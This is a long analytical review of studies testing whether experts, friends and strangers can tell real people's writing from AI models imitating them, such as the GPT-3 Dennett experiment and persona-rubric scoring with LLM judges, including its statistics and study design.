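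A developer would normally discard the poor answers before showing the model to anyone. One reader of the blog suggested that if an expert had picked the best quarter of the model's output, the other experts would have done barely better than chance. Schwitzgebel agreed that their success rate would have fallen but doubted that it would have fallen so far. The rough correction supports him on the effect of removing the poor answers, but it doesn't show how the experts would have done if they had faced only the model's best answer to each question.

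### First names, dashes and "I think"

The length rule and the standard punctuation removed some clues to which answers were Dennett's, but others remained. Dennett referred to colleagues he knew by first name, writing "Dave" and "Jerry", presumably the philosophers David Chalmers, whose work was the subject of one question, and Jerry Fodor. A participant who commented on *Results* had noticed this towards the end of the test and reasoned that a model trained on books would use surnames. The Chalmers question was the second-easiest for the experts. This may be because the first name gave Dennett away, but a single question is weak evidence for that.

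Another commenter scored eight out of ten, partly by ruling out answers that contained the phrase "I think". In both of the questions that Schwitzgebel published in full, three of the model's four answers contain the phrase and Dennett's doesn't. Someone who had never heard of Dennett could therefore have used this rule to cut the options from five to two. The ordinary participants' score of 24% suggests that few of them used it.

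People also looked for cues that weren't there. One participant thought he was being cunning by checking the dashes, but the researchers had made them uniform. Others had conflicting theories about what machines sound like. Dennett ended his answer about free will by joking that anyone who didn't mind losing it would have to be institutionalised. A reader familiar with GPT-3 took the joke for one of the model's typical swerves into another subject, while another reader recognised the answer as Dennett's because of it.

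The length rule may have given the experts a clue. Dennett's answers were complete, and the two published ones end with a punch line, while the model's answers were the opening sentences of what could have been much longer texts. One of the model's replies about free will ends after stating that there are different types of freedom and giving one example. Experts could have rejected it immediately as unfinished, but 11 of the 25 chose it, so those 11 evidently weren't looking for a complete answer.

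Schwitzgebel later found that he had applied the rule wrongly to three of the 40 answers. The most visible error was in the robot question, where one imitation was 77 words long and Dennett's answer was 49. The errors affected the hardest, second-easiest and third-easiest questions, and he reported that leaving those questions out would make no material difference.

Copying would have been a worse problem than any of these. If the model had reproduced whole sentences from Dennett's books, experts who chose them would have been recognising Dennett's own writing. Schwitzgebel tested for this in *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (2022). Plagiarism software found no passage that resembled the training corpus, and a direct search found only five matching strings of seven words or more. Two contained the title of one of Dennett's books, and the other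 three were stock phrases such as "there is no such thing as a". A reader asked whether Dennett's own answers overlapped more with his earlier work. That comparison would have been useful for showing how much a person normally repeats himself.

### When the model sounded more like Dennett than he did

The questions differed greatly in difficulty. On the easiest, 20 of the 25 experts found Dennett's answer, matching the 80% success rate the researchers had predicted for the whole test. On the hardest, only five did. This question asked whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs, and whether a human being differs in an important way from a chess-playing machine, to which we ascribe beliefs as a convenient fiction.

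| Answer, in brief | Source | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Some robots already have beliefs and desires; see Rodney Brooks's work at MIT | Model | 11 |
| The chess computer's internal representations are as much a fiction as anything else we invent to explain it | Model | 8 |
| Smart machines have no beliefs because they cannot act on them; to make a robot with beliefs, have a baby | Dennett | 5 |
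| It would be possible but very difficult | Model | 1 |
| You should build one that can learn, reason and work out what it ought to do | Model | 0 |

Five correct picks out of 25 is exactly chance, so the formula gives a d' of zero. But the experts strongly preferred two of the imitations to Dennett's answer and almost entirely ignored the other two, so they were not guessing. Readers can't tell this pattern from 25 people choosing at random if they see only the percentage of correct picks.

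The experts had a good reason for their mistake. For most of his career, Dennett argued that a thing has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, an approach he called the intentional stance. Chess machines qualify because the best way to predict their moves is to assume they want to protect their queens. He also liked to cite Brooks's robots. In *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, Schwitzgebel (2025) concludes that the model's answer was arguably truer to Dennett's body of work than his own.

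According to Schwitzgebel, Dennett departed from his earlier position because he had become much more sceptical about AI late in life, a view he expressed in only a small part of the corpus. The model was trained on most of his published work, and its answer reflected the view that dominates there. But Dennett also told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence, because he still held that chess computers are agents of a very limited kind. On this account, his view had changed less than it seemed, and he had left out a qualification for the sake of a joke. Either way, an expert who knew his books well had grounds to reject his real answer.

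A reader proposed weighting Dennett's recent writings more heavily in training, which might have helped. Schwitzgebel agreed that this should be possible but warned that too much weight on a small set of texts can produce strange or unstable results. Another reader, Aaron Zimmerman, thought the problem was more basic because Dennett had changed his mind by thinking further, and a model would need to question itself in the same way to reach the same views.

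The free will question is a milder case. Eleven experts chose the model's answer, the unfinished one about types of freedom. That is a standard opening for a compatibilist, someone who holds that free will can exist even if physical causes determine everything we do. Dennett was a famous compatibilist, so the answer fits him, but it would fit hundreds of other philosophers too. His own answer was that the questioner was already exercising free will by asking for reasons. The experts who chose the model's answer matched it to his doctrine and overlooked how little of it was specific to him.

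Another of the model's answers to the same question shows a difference between choosing and rating. It describes *Freedom Evolves*, which Dennett published in 2003, as a book in progress, due out next year. A participant who commented on *The Computerized Philosopher* (2022), the post that invited readers to take the test, pointed out that Dennett could not have written this in 2022 but probably did say it around 2002. The right response is therefore to reject the answer in the forced choice but rate it highly, since the scale refers only to what Dennett "might say". Schwitzgebel conceded the point about dates. Rating answers on what Dennett might say today would have made the two tasks more similar.

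In hindsight, Schwitzgebel thinks GPT-3 captured Dennett's content better than his style, because its prose lacked his wit and sparkle. If so, it was nearly the opposite of a shallow imitation. The published answers partly support this view, since the GPT-3 answers chosen most often are flat in tone but recognisably Dennett's in doctrine. The ratings can't confirm it, because the experts gave each answer one overall score instead of rating content and style separately.

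### Why the real Dennett scored 3.73

On the experts' scale, 3 meant "somewhat like" and 4 meant "a lot like" what Dennett might say. Dennett's own answers averaged 3.73, so a model that gave exactly the same answers would have scored 3.73 too.

The model's answers scored 2.34, which is 2.66 points below the top of the scale, but Dennett's own answers were 1.27 points below it. Dennett shared nearly half of the model's shortfall, so the relevant gap is the remaining 1.39 points. Without the ratings of Dennett's answers, a developer might have spent months trying to close the full 2.66-point gap, even though making the model more like Dennett could not close all of it.

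Several things probably held Dennett's score down. Experts who chose the wrong answer probably rated Dennett's real answer lower. Some judges may avoid the top of any scale, particularly when the label is "exactly". The format was also unusual. A blog reader suggested that most people know Dennett from his books and papers, where he would not be so brief or cryptic. Another participant, who scored seven out of ten, joked that he was a perfect Dennett detector and that Dennett "just wasn't sounding like himself" on the other three questions.

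The experts compared each answer with an idea of Dennett that they had built up over years of reading, and a living person sometimes departs from such an idea. Schwitzgebel describes a replica as a snapshot or an average of what someone has produced. An average may match the experts' idea better than the person does on a given day. A model that scored 4.5 on this scale would probably be a caricature of Dennett, or a version of him without surprises, and not a better replica than a model that scored 3.73.

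Schwitzgebel's student Bhavya Sharma, who built a replica of Schwitzgebel, argues that such models face a trade-off between fidelity to the existing writings and novelty. A replica with perfect fidelity could only quote, while one with too much novelty would no longer be distinctive. Rating how well an answer fits what the person "might say" favours answers close to the existing writings. The forced choice did the same on the robot question, because the experts could judge the answers only by their own sense of what Dennett might say.

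### Newer models and other writers

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how language models are changing research, still relies on the GPT-3 results when it discusses whether experts can recognise machine-written philosophy. Dennett can't answer new questions, and his old answers are a poor basis for a new test. Some have been online since 2022, labelled as genuine, so they may well be in a current model's training data.

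There is good evidence that models have become better at philosophy in general. For *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked philosophy scholars and students in three successive years to rate anonymous answers by professors and OpenAI's models. The panel began with 16 people and shrank to 12. On a five-point scale, GPT-3.5 scored 2.85 in 2023, against 3.45 for the professors. GPT-4 scored 3.75 against 3.82 in 2024, and GPT-4.5 scored 4.35 against 3.91 in 2025. The raters also scored GPT-4.5 higher than the professors for originality, although they said in interviews that it lacked originality.

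These ratings measured qualities such as accuracy, rigour and depth, not likeness to anyone. A model of Dennett built on GPT-4.5 would presumably give fewer poor answers. It might also be clearer and more thorough than Dennett was, and an expert could use that to identify it.

The philosopher Peter Singer has a public chatbot based on his work. Häyry (2025), in *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, interviewed it about sentience and ethics. Häyry knows Singer personally and found the experience "almost authentic", except that the chatbot tended to avoid confrontation at crucial points. Singer had the same impression. He also told the interviewers in IDB's *From Digital Doppelgänger to the Real Philosopher*, who had put the same questions to both, that the chatbot might be "a bit more cautious" than he was. This is a substantial fault in a chatbot based on a philosopher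 famous for uncomfortable conclusions. But everyone knew which answers came from the machine, so these impressions can't show whether its caution would let people identify it in a blind test.

Häyry's title, like the robot question, raises the question of whether a philosopher can be less faithful to his own philosophy than his replica is. Singer (2025) replied in *Am I standing in the way of my own philosophy?* that this sometimes happens, and gave Hegel as a possible example because the Prussian state paid his salary.

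The closest recent test is *Can AI Replace Me Already?* (May 2026), for which the political essayist Hanania wrote two short opinion pieces and had Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT each write their own versions of both. He then asked his readers to pick out his version of each piece from the three. For the piece about a Senate primary, 67% of 613 readers chose correctly, but for the one about housing policy only 47% of 592 did, while 38% chose Claude's version. Of those who chose one of these two versions of the housing piece, 55% chose Hanania's. Regular readers did no better than occasional ones on either piece.

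The models had an advantage over GPT-3 because Hanania's prompts told them which opinions to express and which arguments to use. They only had to supply his manner and the supporting details, so the test can't show whether they would have come up with his views. His readers were also self-selected, and the test used only two essays.

Even so, the readers made much the same mistake as the Dennett experts. Claude's piece about housing mentioned Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador, whom Hanania has often written about. Of the 32 people who mentioned Bukele or El Salvador when explaining their choice, 22 had chosen wrongly. Like GPT-3's reference to Rodney Brooks, Claude's reference to Bukele was one that well-informed readers associated with the author but that the author's own text did not contain.

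## Can friends recognise a model of someone they know?

The experts who tried to pick out Daniel Dennett's answers knew him mainly from his books. Friends know a person from years of conversation, so they might notice things that a reader could not, such as how the person takes a joke. Three studies tested whether people can distinguish someone they know from a model of that person. All three used models released in 2024, so the success rates are a poor guide to what a current model could do, but the judges' habits are less likely to have changed.

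### Three minutes with a friend or a model

Shi and colleagues built models of 12 people and recruited 114 participants who already knew them to some degree. In each round, a participant chatted by text for three minutes with either the real person or a model. The participant then guessed which it was, rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that the partner was human, and learned the truth before the next chat. Neither accuracy nor ratings changed significantly over the rounds, even though this feedback could have taught participants what to look for.

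Each chat started from a topic shown on the screen. The topics ranged from ones that needed little personal knowledge, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, to ones that depended on it, such as a favourite trip with friends.

Three of the models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1) had only a prompt with a sample chat and some retrieved memories. The rest were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The researchers fine-tuned these on the target person's messages, and the computing cost less than $5. The largest training sets contained about 13,000 replies on average and the smallest contained 500.

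The table compares the real people with five of the eight models. The pass rates and average ratings come from Shi and colleagues, while the d' values and standardised gaps are new calculations based on them.

| Chat partner | Judged human | d' | Average rating | Standardised gap in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real person | 70.5% | – | 4.77 | – |
| Llama, about 13,000 replies, with memory | 44.4% | 0.68 | 3.75 | 0.5 |
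| Llama, 500 replies, with memory | 25.4% | 1.20 | 2.97 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.0% | 1.21 | 2.90 | 1.1 |
| o1 | 12.5% | 1.69 | 2.12 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 2.15 | 2.08 | 1.7 |

Participants mistook the real person for an AI in 29.5% of chats, so a perfect replica would have passed 70.5% of the time. That is the benchmark for the best model, which passed 44.4% of the time.

This was a yes/no test, so the real people's pass rate is the hit rate and a model's pass rate is the false-alarm rate. For the best model, z(0.705) is 0.54 and z(0.444) is −0.14, which gives a d' of 0.68. A participant with that sensitivity who saw the real person and the model side by side would pick the real person about 68% of the time. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives about 94%.

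The 95% interval for the best model's d' runs from about 0.4 to 1.0, so participants could detect even this model to some extent. The interval should probably be wider, because the calculation treats all chats as independent even though each participant contributed about nine. Some of the published pass rates don't quite fit the published numbers of chats. The paper's text at one point gives the best model 44.12% and 3.65, but its table gives 44.44% and 3.75, which the calculations here use.

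A model trained on 500 replies matched the best prompted model, Claude, whose result was rather poor. Shi and colleagues cite this match to stress how little data an effective imitation needs, but going from 500 replies to 13,000 made much more difference.

Participants mostly caught the prompted models by their tone. One participant asked Claude whether it had ever faked an excuse to get out of a group event. Claude used the right abbreviations but wrote a long confession about a Christmas party it regretted missing. The participant rated it 2 and complained of "way too much enthusiasm". The fine-tuned models' fault was that they abruptly changed the subject or their opinion mid-chat.

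Asking about the present, such as the recent Super Bowl halftime show or where the partner was at that moment, was a more reliable way to identify any of the models. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work, because the models answered no. A question about the halftime show detects missing information about recent events, and a model could lack that information and still capture the person's views perfectly.

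The d' values combine participants' ability to notice flaws in the likeness with their ability to recognise AI chat in general. Participants knew that the alternative to their friend was an AI, so they could succeed using only the second ability. This may explain much of GPT-4o's d' of 2.15. A group of strangers judging the same chats would have shown how much, but Shi and colleagues did not include one.

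### Confidence that a partner is human

Each standardised gap in the table is the difference between two average ratings, divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Multiplying each standard error by the square root of the number of chats gives standard deviations of 1.86 for the real people and 2.08 for the best model. The typical spread is the square root of their average variance, which is 1.97. The average ratings differ by 1.02 points, so the standardised gap is 1.02 / 1.97, or about 0.5.

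The gaps put the models in the same order as d' but are all smaller, probably because the rating scale is bounded. GPT-4o averaged 2.08 on a scale that starts at 1, so a worse imitation could hardly have scored much lower. Differences in how participants used the scale would also have increased the spread of the ratings. An AUC would avoid the first problem, but calculating it requires the individual ratings.

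The ratings recorded participants' confidence in their yes/no verdict, so the two columns should agree. This agreement doesn't show that a discrimination test and a rubric rating give the same result, because nobody in the study scored how well a reply matched the person's opinions, facts or reasoning.

Two of the published chats show that a participant's confidence can differ widely from the model's likeness to the friend. One participant asked a fine-tuned model which class it had consistently skipped. The model said it had skipped an insane number of classes, then that it had skipped none, and then that it disliked theatre and the humanities. The participant gave it a 7 and praised its authentic attitude to humanities classes. Another participant gave a 6 to a model that claimed to have bought an expensive camera, despite not remembering the friend ever being interested in photography.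 A judge scoring facts or consistency should have marked both models down.

Comparing ratings by topic is a rough substitute for separate scores. Adding the memory system to the model trained on the most replies raised its average rating on personal topics from 3.50 to 4.17 and lowered it on general topics from 3.48 to 3.19. Shi and colleagues noticed that models with memory sometimes brought up remembered details where they didn't belong, which might explain the fall. But either change could be due to chance, and the overall pass rate rose only from 42.1% to 44.4%.

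### Strangers preferred the model to the real person

Guo and colleagues did include strangers as judges. Their target person was a volunteer who gave them about 73,000 private messages from a ten-year period. For each of 60 prompts, judges saw the volunteer's own reply and replies from five versions of Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, and ranked them by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. The other five were strangers who had only a short profile covering the volunteer's work, education and demographics.

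The friends ranked the volunteer's own replies first more often than those of any model. The strangers clearly preferred the replies from a version that had a memory of the volunteer's past messages but no fine-tuning (p = 0.00000005), and found them more convincing than the volunteer's own. The versions without fine-tuning, including this one, did worst among the friends.

For the strangers, d' between this model and the real replies was therefore below zero. Guo and colleagues do not explain the strangers' preference, but the replies to one prompt may show a reason. When asked about big cities and small ones, the volunteer chose big cities outright because you meet more people there. The model with memory also leaned towards big cities, but added that it sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town. Someone who has only a profile must judge which reply sounds like a thoughtful person of that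 kind, and the balanced one probably does. A friend may know that the volunteer doesn't usually hedge. This explanation is a guess from a single prompt.

The friends ranked the volunteer's replies above those of the best model, which combined memory with fine-tuning (p = 0.006), but the margin was modest. The same friends preferred one model to another in 61% of pairs, with a p-value about ten times smaller. So they probably ranked the volunteer above the best model in fewer than 60% of pairs, which would put d' below about 0.4. Guo and colleagues conclude that all the models remain "substantially below human performance", but that is a strong description of such a small difference. Their tests also treat every ranking as independent, although only seven people made the rankings.

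The rankings seem to reflect a single sense of likeness. Friends preferred fine-tuning alone to message search alone in 61% of pairs, the two combined to fine-tuning alone in 61%, and the two combined to message search alone in 69%. Treated as two-way choices, these win rates correspond to distances of 0.39, 0.41 and 0.72. If friends judge all replies on one dimension, the two shorter distances should add up to the longest, and their sum, 0.80, is close to it.

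### Style from fine-tuning, opinions from old messages

Half of the 60 prompts were everyday questions, such as what news the volunteer had seen recently. The other half asked for opinions, such as whether facts or opinions matter more in the news. Guo and colleagues compared the two halves and found that fine-tuning helped mainly with the everyday questions, while retrieved messages and memory helped more with opinions. The versions that combined fine-tuning with either form of retrieval did best overall, which is consistent with each supplying something the other lacks.

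When asked about films, the version with only fine-tuning gave a short, casual reply that named mysteries and science fiction, then asked the question back. The version with only message search named action and fantasy and mentioned *The Lord of the Rings*, but its phrasing was less individual. The combined version was casual and specific, and named *Interstellar*. Guo and colleagues use these replies to illustrate how old messages anchor a model's tastes. But the two versions that could search the messages gave different favourite genres, and the example does not include the volunteer's own preferences.

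The automatic measures, which compare the words in a model's reply with those in the real one, are also weak evidence for the split. The versions with only search or only memory covered more of the volunteer's words (29% and 36%) than the fine-tuned one (21%). Guo and colleagues attribute this to better grounding in past messages, but longer replies would produce the same pattern. Grounding also can't explain why coverage fell to 17% and 16% when the researchers added search or memory to the fine-tuned model.

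So the division between style and opinions rests mainly on the friends' rankings by type of question. It fits the study by Shi and colleagues, in which memory received higher ratings on personal topics. Neither study had judges score style and opinions separately, and an answer to an everyday question contains some of each. When asked about cities, the version with only fine-tuning came close to a shallow imitation. It replied that the question was a tough one and that both had their appeal, then asked what the other person thought.

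### Friends imitating friends

Wellyanto and colleagues also tested how well a human friend can imitate the target person, a comparison the other two studies lack. In their Personal Imitation Game, the players all know one another, and an interrogator has to pick the target over an impersonator in a shared chat.

Ten groups of three friends played first, and each person took each role once. They had up to ten minutes to discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules banned personal questions that would have revealed the answer immediately, such as what the interrogator had given the target person for their last birthday.

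The researchers then replaced one player with a model of their lead author, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The interrogators and human impersonators were 20 friends who had known him for 2 to 13 years, and none of them knew that a model would take part. The model competed against a friend who was also imitating the author in the first round, and against the author himself in the final round.

| Competitors | Interrogators' choices | Share, with 95% interval |
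|---|---|---|
| Target person and a friend imitating them | Target person in 17 of 30 rounds | 57% (39% to 73%) |
| Model and a friend, both imitating the author | Model in 7 of 10 rounds | 70% (40% to 89%) |
| Author and model | Author in 13 of 20 rounds | 65% (43% to 82%) |

All three intervals include 50%, so any of the results could come from guessing. Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge this and present the order of the results as a hypothesis. The score of 13 out of 20 converts to a d' of 0.54, with an interval from about −0.25 to 1.3. The model could therefore be impossible to tell from the author, or as easy to detect as Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the study by Shi and colleagues.

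Failing to find a difference means little with so few rounds. The friends had to choose correctly in at least 15 of 20 rounds for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. If their true rate of picking the author were 68%, the rate implied by Shi and colleagues' best model, they would have reached 15 only about one time in three.

The results also can't show that the model does better against a friend (70%) than against the author (35%), because the rounds differed in topic and always came in the same order. By the final round, the interrogators had already read the model's messages, and half of them had spent a round imitating the author. The author was also answering two chats at once, and he knew what the interrogators would be looking for because he had designed the study.

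The round between the model and a friend measured which imitation was more convincing. It was not a discrimination test, because neither competitor was the author. It is still useful because it provides a human baseline for the model's score.

In 13 of the 30 all-human rounds, friends successfully passed themselves off as each other. A friend who imitates you for ten minutes keeps his own opinions and ways of reasoning, so an interrogator can be fooled by something far short of a full replica. The interrogators didn't realise how hard the task was, as they were right 57% of the time but 80% confident on average. Even those who chose wrongly were 72% sure.

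The cues that interrogators noticed help explain this. Wellyanto and colleagues sorted the cues that players mentioned in interviews into twelve kinds. Most groups relied on four: word choice, typing habits such as emojis and misspellings, diligence, and sociability. They rarely mentioned values and preferences. The task of rescuing an elephant gives people few occasions to express these, so a shallow imitation has a good chance of passing this test.

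### Too many emojis and no arguments

Seven interrogators chose the model of the lead author over the author himself, and five of them cited style as a reason. Other participants thought the model overdid his style. One complained about "the overuse of emojis". Another noticed that it used "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. A third recognised "let's gooooo" as one of the author's phrases but said he normally saves it for the end of a conversation.

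These messages caricatured the author's manner by using his real habits too often and at the wrong moments. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it contained a written profile of his most distinctive habits and firm instructions to follow it. Such profiles usually leave out how rarely a person uses each habit. The prompt also included an instruction not to repeat messages, but six participants still noticed repetition.

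The model was also too agreeable. One participant called it incompetent and got no response, which made him suspicious because the real author "would've pushed back". Another said the author would have been more proactive. A writing sample does little to correct these failures to react. When the real author mentioned New Orleans, where he had been to a bachelor party with one of the participants, the model saw the exchange but didn't respond to it.

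Wellyanto and colleagues suspect the prompt here too, because an instruction to stay on topic discourages disagreement. A model that is polite by default would behave the same way, and they found that their personality scores mostly counterbalanced that politeness. We can't know which explanation is right without versions of the system that leave out one component at a time. Peter Singer described a similar fault in a different system when he complained that his chatbot was too cautious.

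An imitation can use a person's habits too much or too little, and the prompt seems to affect which. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) tested several newer models on reviews by individual writers, with a prompt that told them not to copy sentences or phrases. Most reused phrases less than the human reviewers did, since people naturally have favourite expressions. Gemini 3 Pro copied parts of the training reviews anyway. The models also kept recognisable styles of their own.

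Models can exaggerate opinions too. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports an analysis by Florès of "digital twins", models that answer surveys in place of real people. Even with up to 500 of each person's earlier answers, the twins' responses were easier to predict from a few profile details than the real people's, so the twins were in effect more typical of their profiles than real people are. The earlier answers did not improve accuracy either, which was 0.757 with them and 0.765 with demographic details alone.

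### Does it help to know the person well?

Knowing the volunteer at all made a large difference in the study by Guo and colleagues. It is much less clear that close friends are better judges than casual ones.

Shi and colleagues asked participants how close they were to the target person, from strangers to close family, and how often the two texted. Texting frequency and experience with AI predicted accuracy, but closeness did not. Even siblings struggled if they rarely texted each other. This makes sense because the test was conducted by text message, and a sister may know her brother's opinions and temperament well but have little idea how he types.

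Wellyanto and colleagues had friends rate the strength of their relationships. In the games with the model, closeness to the author barely correlated with the interrogators' choices (−0.08 in the opening round and 0.11 in the final one). In the all-human games, the closest group failed in all three of its rounds, while two other close groups succeeded in all of theirs. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that closeness helps the impersonator as well as the interrogator. That may be true, but guessing at random would give similar results. One group in eight would get all three rounds right by luck and one in eight would get all three wrong, so among ten groups we would expect one or two of each.

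A workplace experiment also found only a small advantage. In *The Wade Test*, Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024) asked employees to distinguish their chief executive's answers from those of an AI trained on his past messages. Employees correctly identified the AI's answers 59% of the time. The rate was 62% among staff who had been at the company for three years or more and 58% among newer staff, according to Harvard Business Review's *Why CEOs Should Think Twice Before Using AI to Write Messages* (2025). With 105 employees, this four-point difference could easily be due to chance. These rates also can't be converted to d' without knowing how often employees mistook the chief executive's real answers for the AI's.

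### Is identity "recognized, not graded"?

Wellyanto and colleagues defend their forced-choice test by claiming that identity in conversation is "recognized, not graded", and that the people closest to someone are the most discerning judges. Their own data and those of Shi and colleagues provide little support for the second claim, though the contrast Guo and colleagues found between friends and strangers provides some.

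One advantage of a forced choice is that judges can use whatever they know, including things they couldn't have listed beforehand. A friend who notices that "let's gooooo" came too early is using knowledge that nobody would have thought to put on a written scale. The same goes for the bachelor party in New Orleans.

Choudhury and colleagues found that employees rated answers they believed were the AI's as less helpful, even when the chief executive had written them. In a second experiment with a general audience, labelling an answer as AI-generated lowered its rating regardless of who had written it. A rating can therefore depend on a guess the rater has already made about the source, as may have happened with the Dennett experts. Ratings of likeness seem even more vulnerable to this than ratings of helpfulness.

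Wellyanto and colleagues asked their interrogators to grade only their own confidence, so their study can't show that recognition works better than grading. Interrogators chose the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, so recognition did not work very well. In the study by Guo and colleagues, friends ranked six replies in an order that fits a single scale, so friends can also express degrees of likeness.

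The friends could also explain what was wrong, such as too many emojis, no disagreement or too little initiative. Once one group has named these faults, the next group could rate each one separately.

The chief executive, Wade Foster, was in a sense the closest judge, since the AI was a model of him. He told Harvard Business Review that none of the AI's answers had made him think "That's not me!", but that some had made him think "I kind of disagree". If he had been asked only whether the answers sounded like him, the AI would have passed and his disagreement would not have been recorded.

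## Can rubric scores tell a true likeness from a near miss?

A rubric with one score for voice and another for opinions would have recorded both that the AI sounded like Wade Foster and that he disagreed with some of its answers. But such scores may not be reliable, because a near miss is fluent, sensible and suited to the situation, and a judge may give it high marks for those qualities alone.

### Building a persona rubric

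The first step is to choose the dimensions, the qualities that get separate scores. In *From Memory to Behavior*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built models of six social media influencers and scored the models' replies to followers on memory, speaking style and "reaction process". Reaction process is how a situation, such as a hostile comment, leads to an internal state, such as anger, and then to behavior, such as a sharp rebuff. They included it because replies to followers are short and rarely need facts, so likeness depends largely on how the influencer handles praise, questions and attacks.

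The choice of dimensions also affects what kind of person can score well. *PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses eight dimensions, including knowledge accuracy, emotional expression and "interaction richness", the breadth and depth of a character's social responses. Interaction richness rewards lively role-play whether or not it resembles the person, so Ruth Ansell's clipped answers would probably score badly on it, and a chattier model of her would score better than Ruth herself.

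The next step is to write a short description, called an anchor, of what earns each score. Li and colleagues gave their LLM judges the anchors below. The right-hand column is invented and applies them to the question of whether to close the old footbridge.

| Score | Anchor | What a model of Ruth might write to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | "clearly consistent with the target profile or role" | Close it, because nobody has inspected it, in one dry sentence |
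| 4 | "more consistent than inconsistent" | Close it for the same reason, in the style of a council notice |
| 3 | "mixed, borderline, or genuinely uncertain" | Some points on each side, then a question to the reader |
| 2 | "more inconsistent than consistent" | Keep it open for old times' sake, but perhaps inspect it one day |
| 1 | "clearly inconsistent with the target profile or role" | Keep it open, because closing it would hurt people's feelings |

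These anchors leave the judge to decide what counts as consistent. The shallow imitation, "Leave it be", has Ruth's voice but somebody else's opinion, so a judge who focuses on the opinion could give it a 2 and one who focuses on the voice could give it a 4.

More concrete anchors reduce this freedom. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, scored whether messages to a chatbot seemed to come from real users. For brevity, their example of a 1 is a long, polished request for a structured comparison of headphones, and their example of a 5 is "best headphones for flights?". Two judges could hardly disagree about which message is briefer. Anchors like these would be much harder to write for Ruth's views on public safety.

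The judge then receives the person's profile, the conversation so far and the answer to score. An LLM judge's training data may cover a famous character well, but it is unlikely to cover an obscure influencer. Peng and colleagues therefore used a model to extract notes on facts, habits and reactions from each influencer's real replies. They grouped similar notes and gave the judge one from each group, which would be ten notes out of 200. The judge deducts points for the errors it finds. The resulting scores correlated only moderately with human judgement.

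Finally, researchers average the scores across answers, and often across dimensions and judges. In *PersonaArena*, three LLM judges score independently. If they disagree too much, each submits its reasons and evidence, and a fourth model decides the score. The final scores correlated with human ratings at 0.683, barely above the best single judge's 0.669. That judge was also closer to the human ratings on four of the eight dimensions, so the debate added little.

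For one influencer in Peng and colleagues' study, the simplest prompting method scored 96 for memory, 46 for style and 71 for reactions, while their own method scored 96, 59 and 78. Every method did well on memory, so including it in an average makes the methods look more alike than they are.

### What a rubric adds to a discrimination test

A developer who sees scores of 96, 46 and 71 knows to work on style first. If the developer learns only that a friend can pick out the real influencer nine times out of ten, it isn't clear what to fix. Judges can locate faults even more precisely by scoring each sentence separately. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) reports that this catches small inconsistencies that are missed when the whole response gets one score. For example, if a model of Ruth wrote four gruff sentences and then a fifth hoping that everyone felt heard, the fifth would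 score lower than the rest.

Rubrics with LLM judges are also easy to use at scale. The Dennett experiment needed 25 experts on his work to collect 250 choices. Li and colleagues scored thousands of replies with each of several judge models, and had half a million replies available.

LLM judges can also agree well with people. *From Facts to Insights* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), people and an LLM judge filled in the same checklist. On how well a response embodied its persona, the judge's agreement with three people, measured by kappa to correct for chance, was between 0.77 and 0.83. The judge agreed less with people on the more subjective criteria, but people also agreed less with each other on those.

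A rubric can also cover questions the target person never answered, as long as the judge has a good profile of the person. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to remove the need for a reliable profile. Their model plays a user known only from a chat. It describes its own personality in a questionnaire, then chooses what to do in 30 scenarios and writes answers to 18 prompts, which an LLM judge scores from 1 to 5. Their measure is the correlation between the self-description and the behaviour.

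This method can detect when a model contradicts itself, but a model of Ruth that described itself as gentle and then behaved gently would pass whether or not Ruth is gentle. For well-documented public figures and characters, the average correlation was 0.92 when the prompt stated their traits and 0.74 when it contained only their dialogue. Part of the score therefore reflects how plainly the prompt describes a personality. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not establish that a model is faithful to a human being.

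### Easy mismatches and near misses

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether judges can recognise a near miss. They used replies written to express a high or low level of one of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In one scenario, Kevion congratulates his friend Eesha on finishing her book. In the high-openness reply, Eesha thanks him and says she has a creative idea for what they should do next.

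The researchers made an easy mismatch by keeping this reply and changing the profile from high to low openness. The judge saw each combination separately and should have given the mismatch a much lower score.

Each group in the hard set contained one correct combination and two near misses. Eesha's reply for high agreeableness, for example, is warm and grateful. To make one kind of near miss, the researchers kept the agreeable profile but used the reply written for high extraversion, which also thanks Kevion but proposes dinner and drinks. To make the other kind, they kept the grateful reply but changed the profile to high neuroticism, which describes someone sensitive and prone to worry.

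The table gives results as percentages. AUC here compares correct combinations with mismatches from the whole set, while pair AUC compares them only within a group. Strict accuracy is the share of groups in which the correct combination scored higher than every mismatch, so a tie counts as a failure. PRISM is Li and colleagues' own scoring method.

| Judge and method | Easy AUC | Hard AUC | Hard pair AUC | Hard strict accuracy |
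|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, one overall score | 99.4 | 87.8 | 90.5 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.4, one overall score | 99.0 | 78.0 | 78.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, one overall score | 97.5 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 40.9 |
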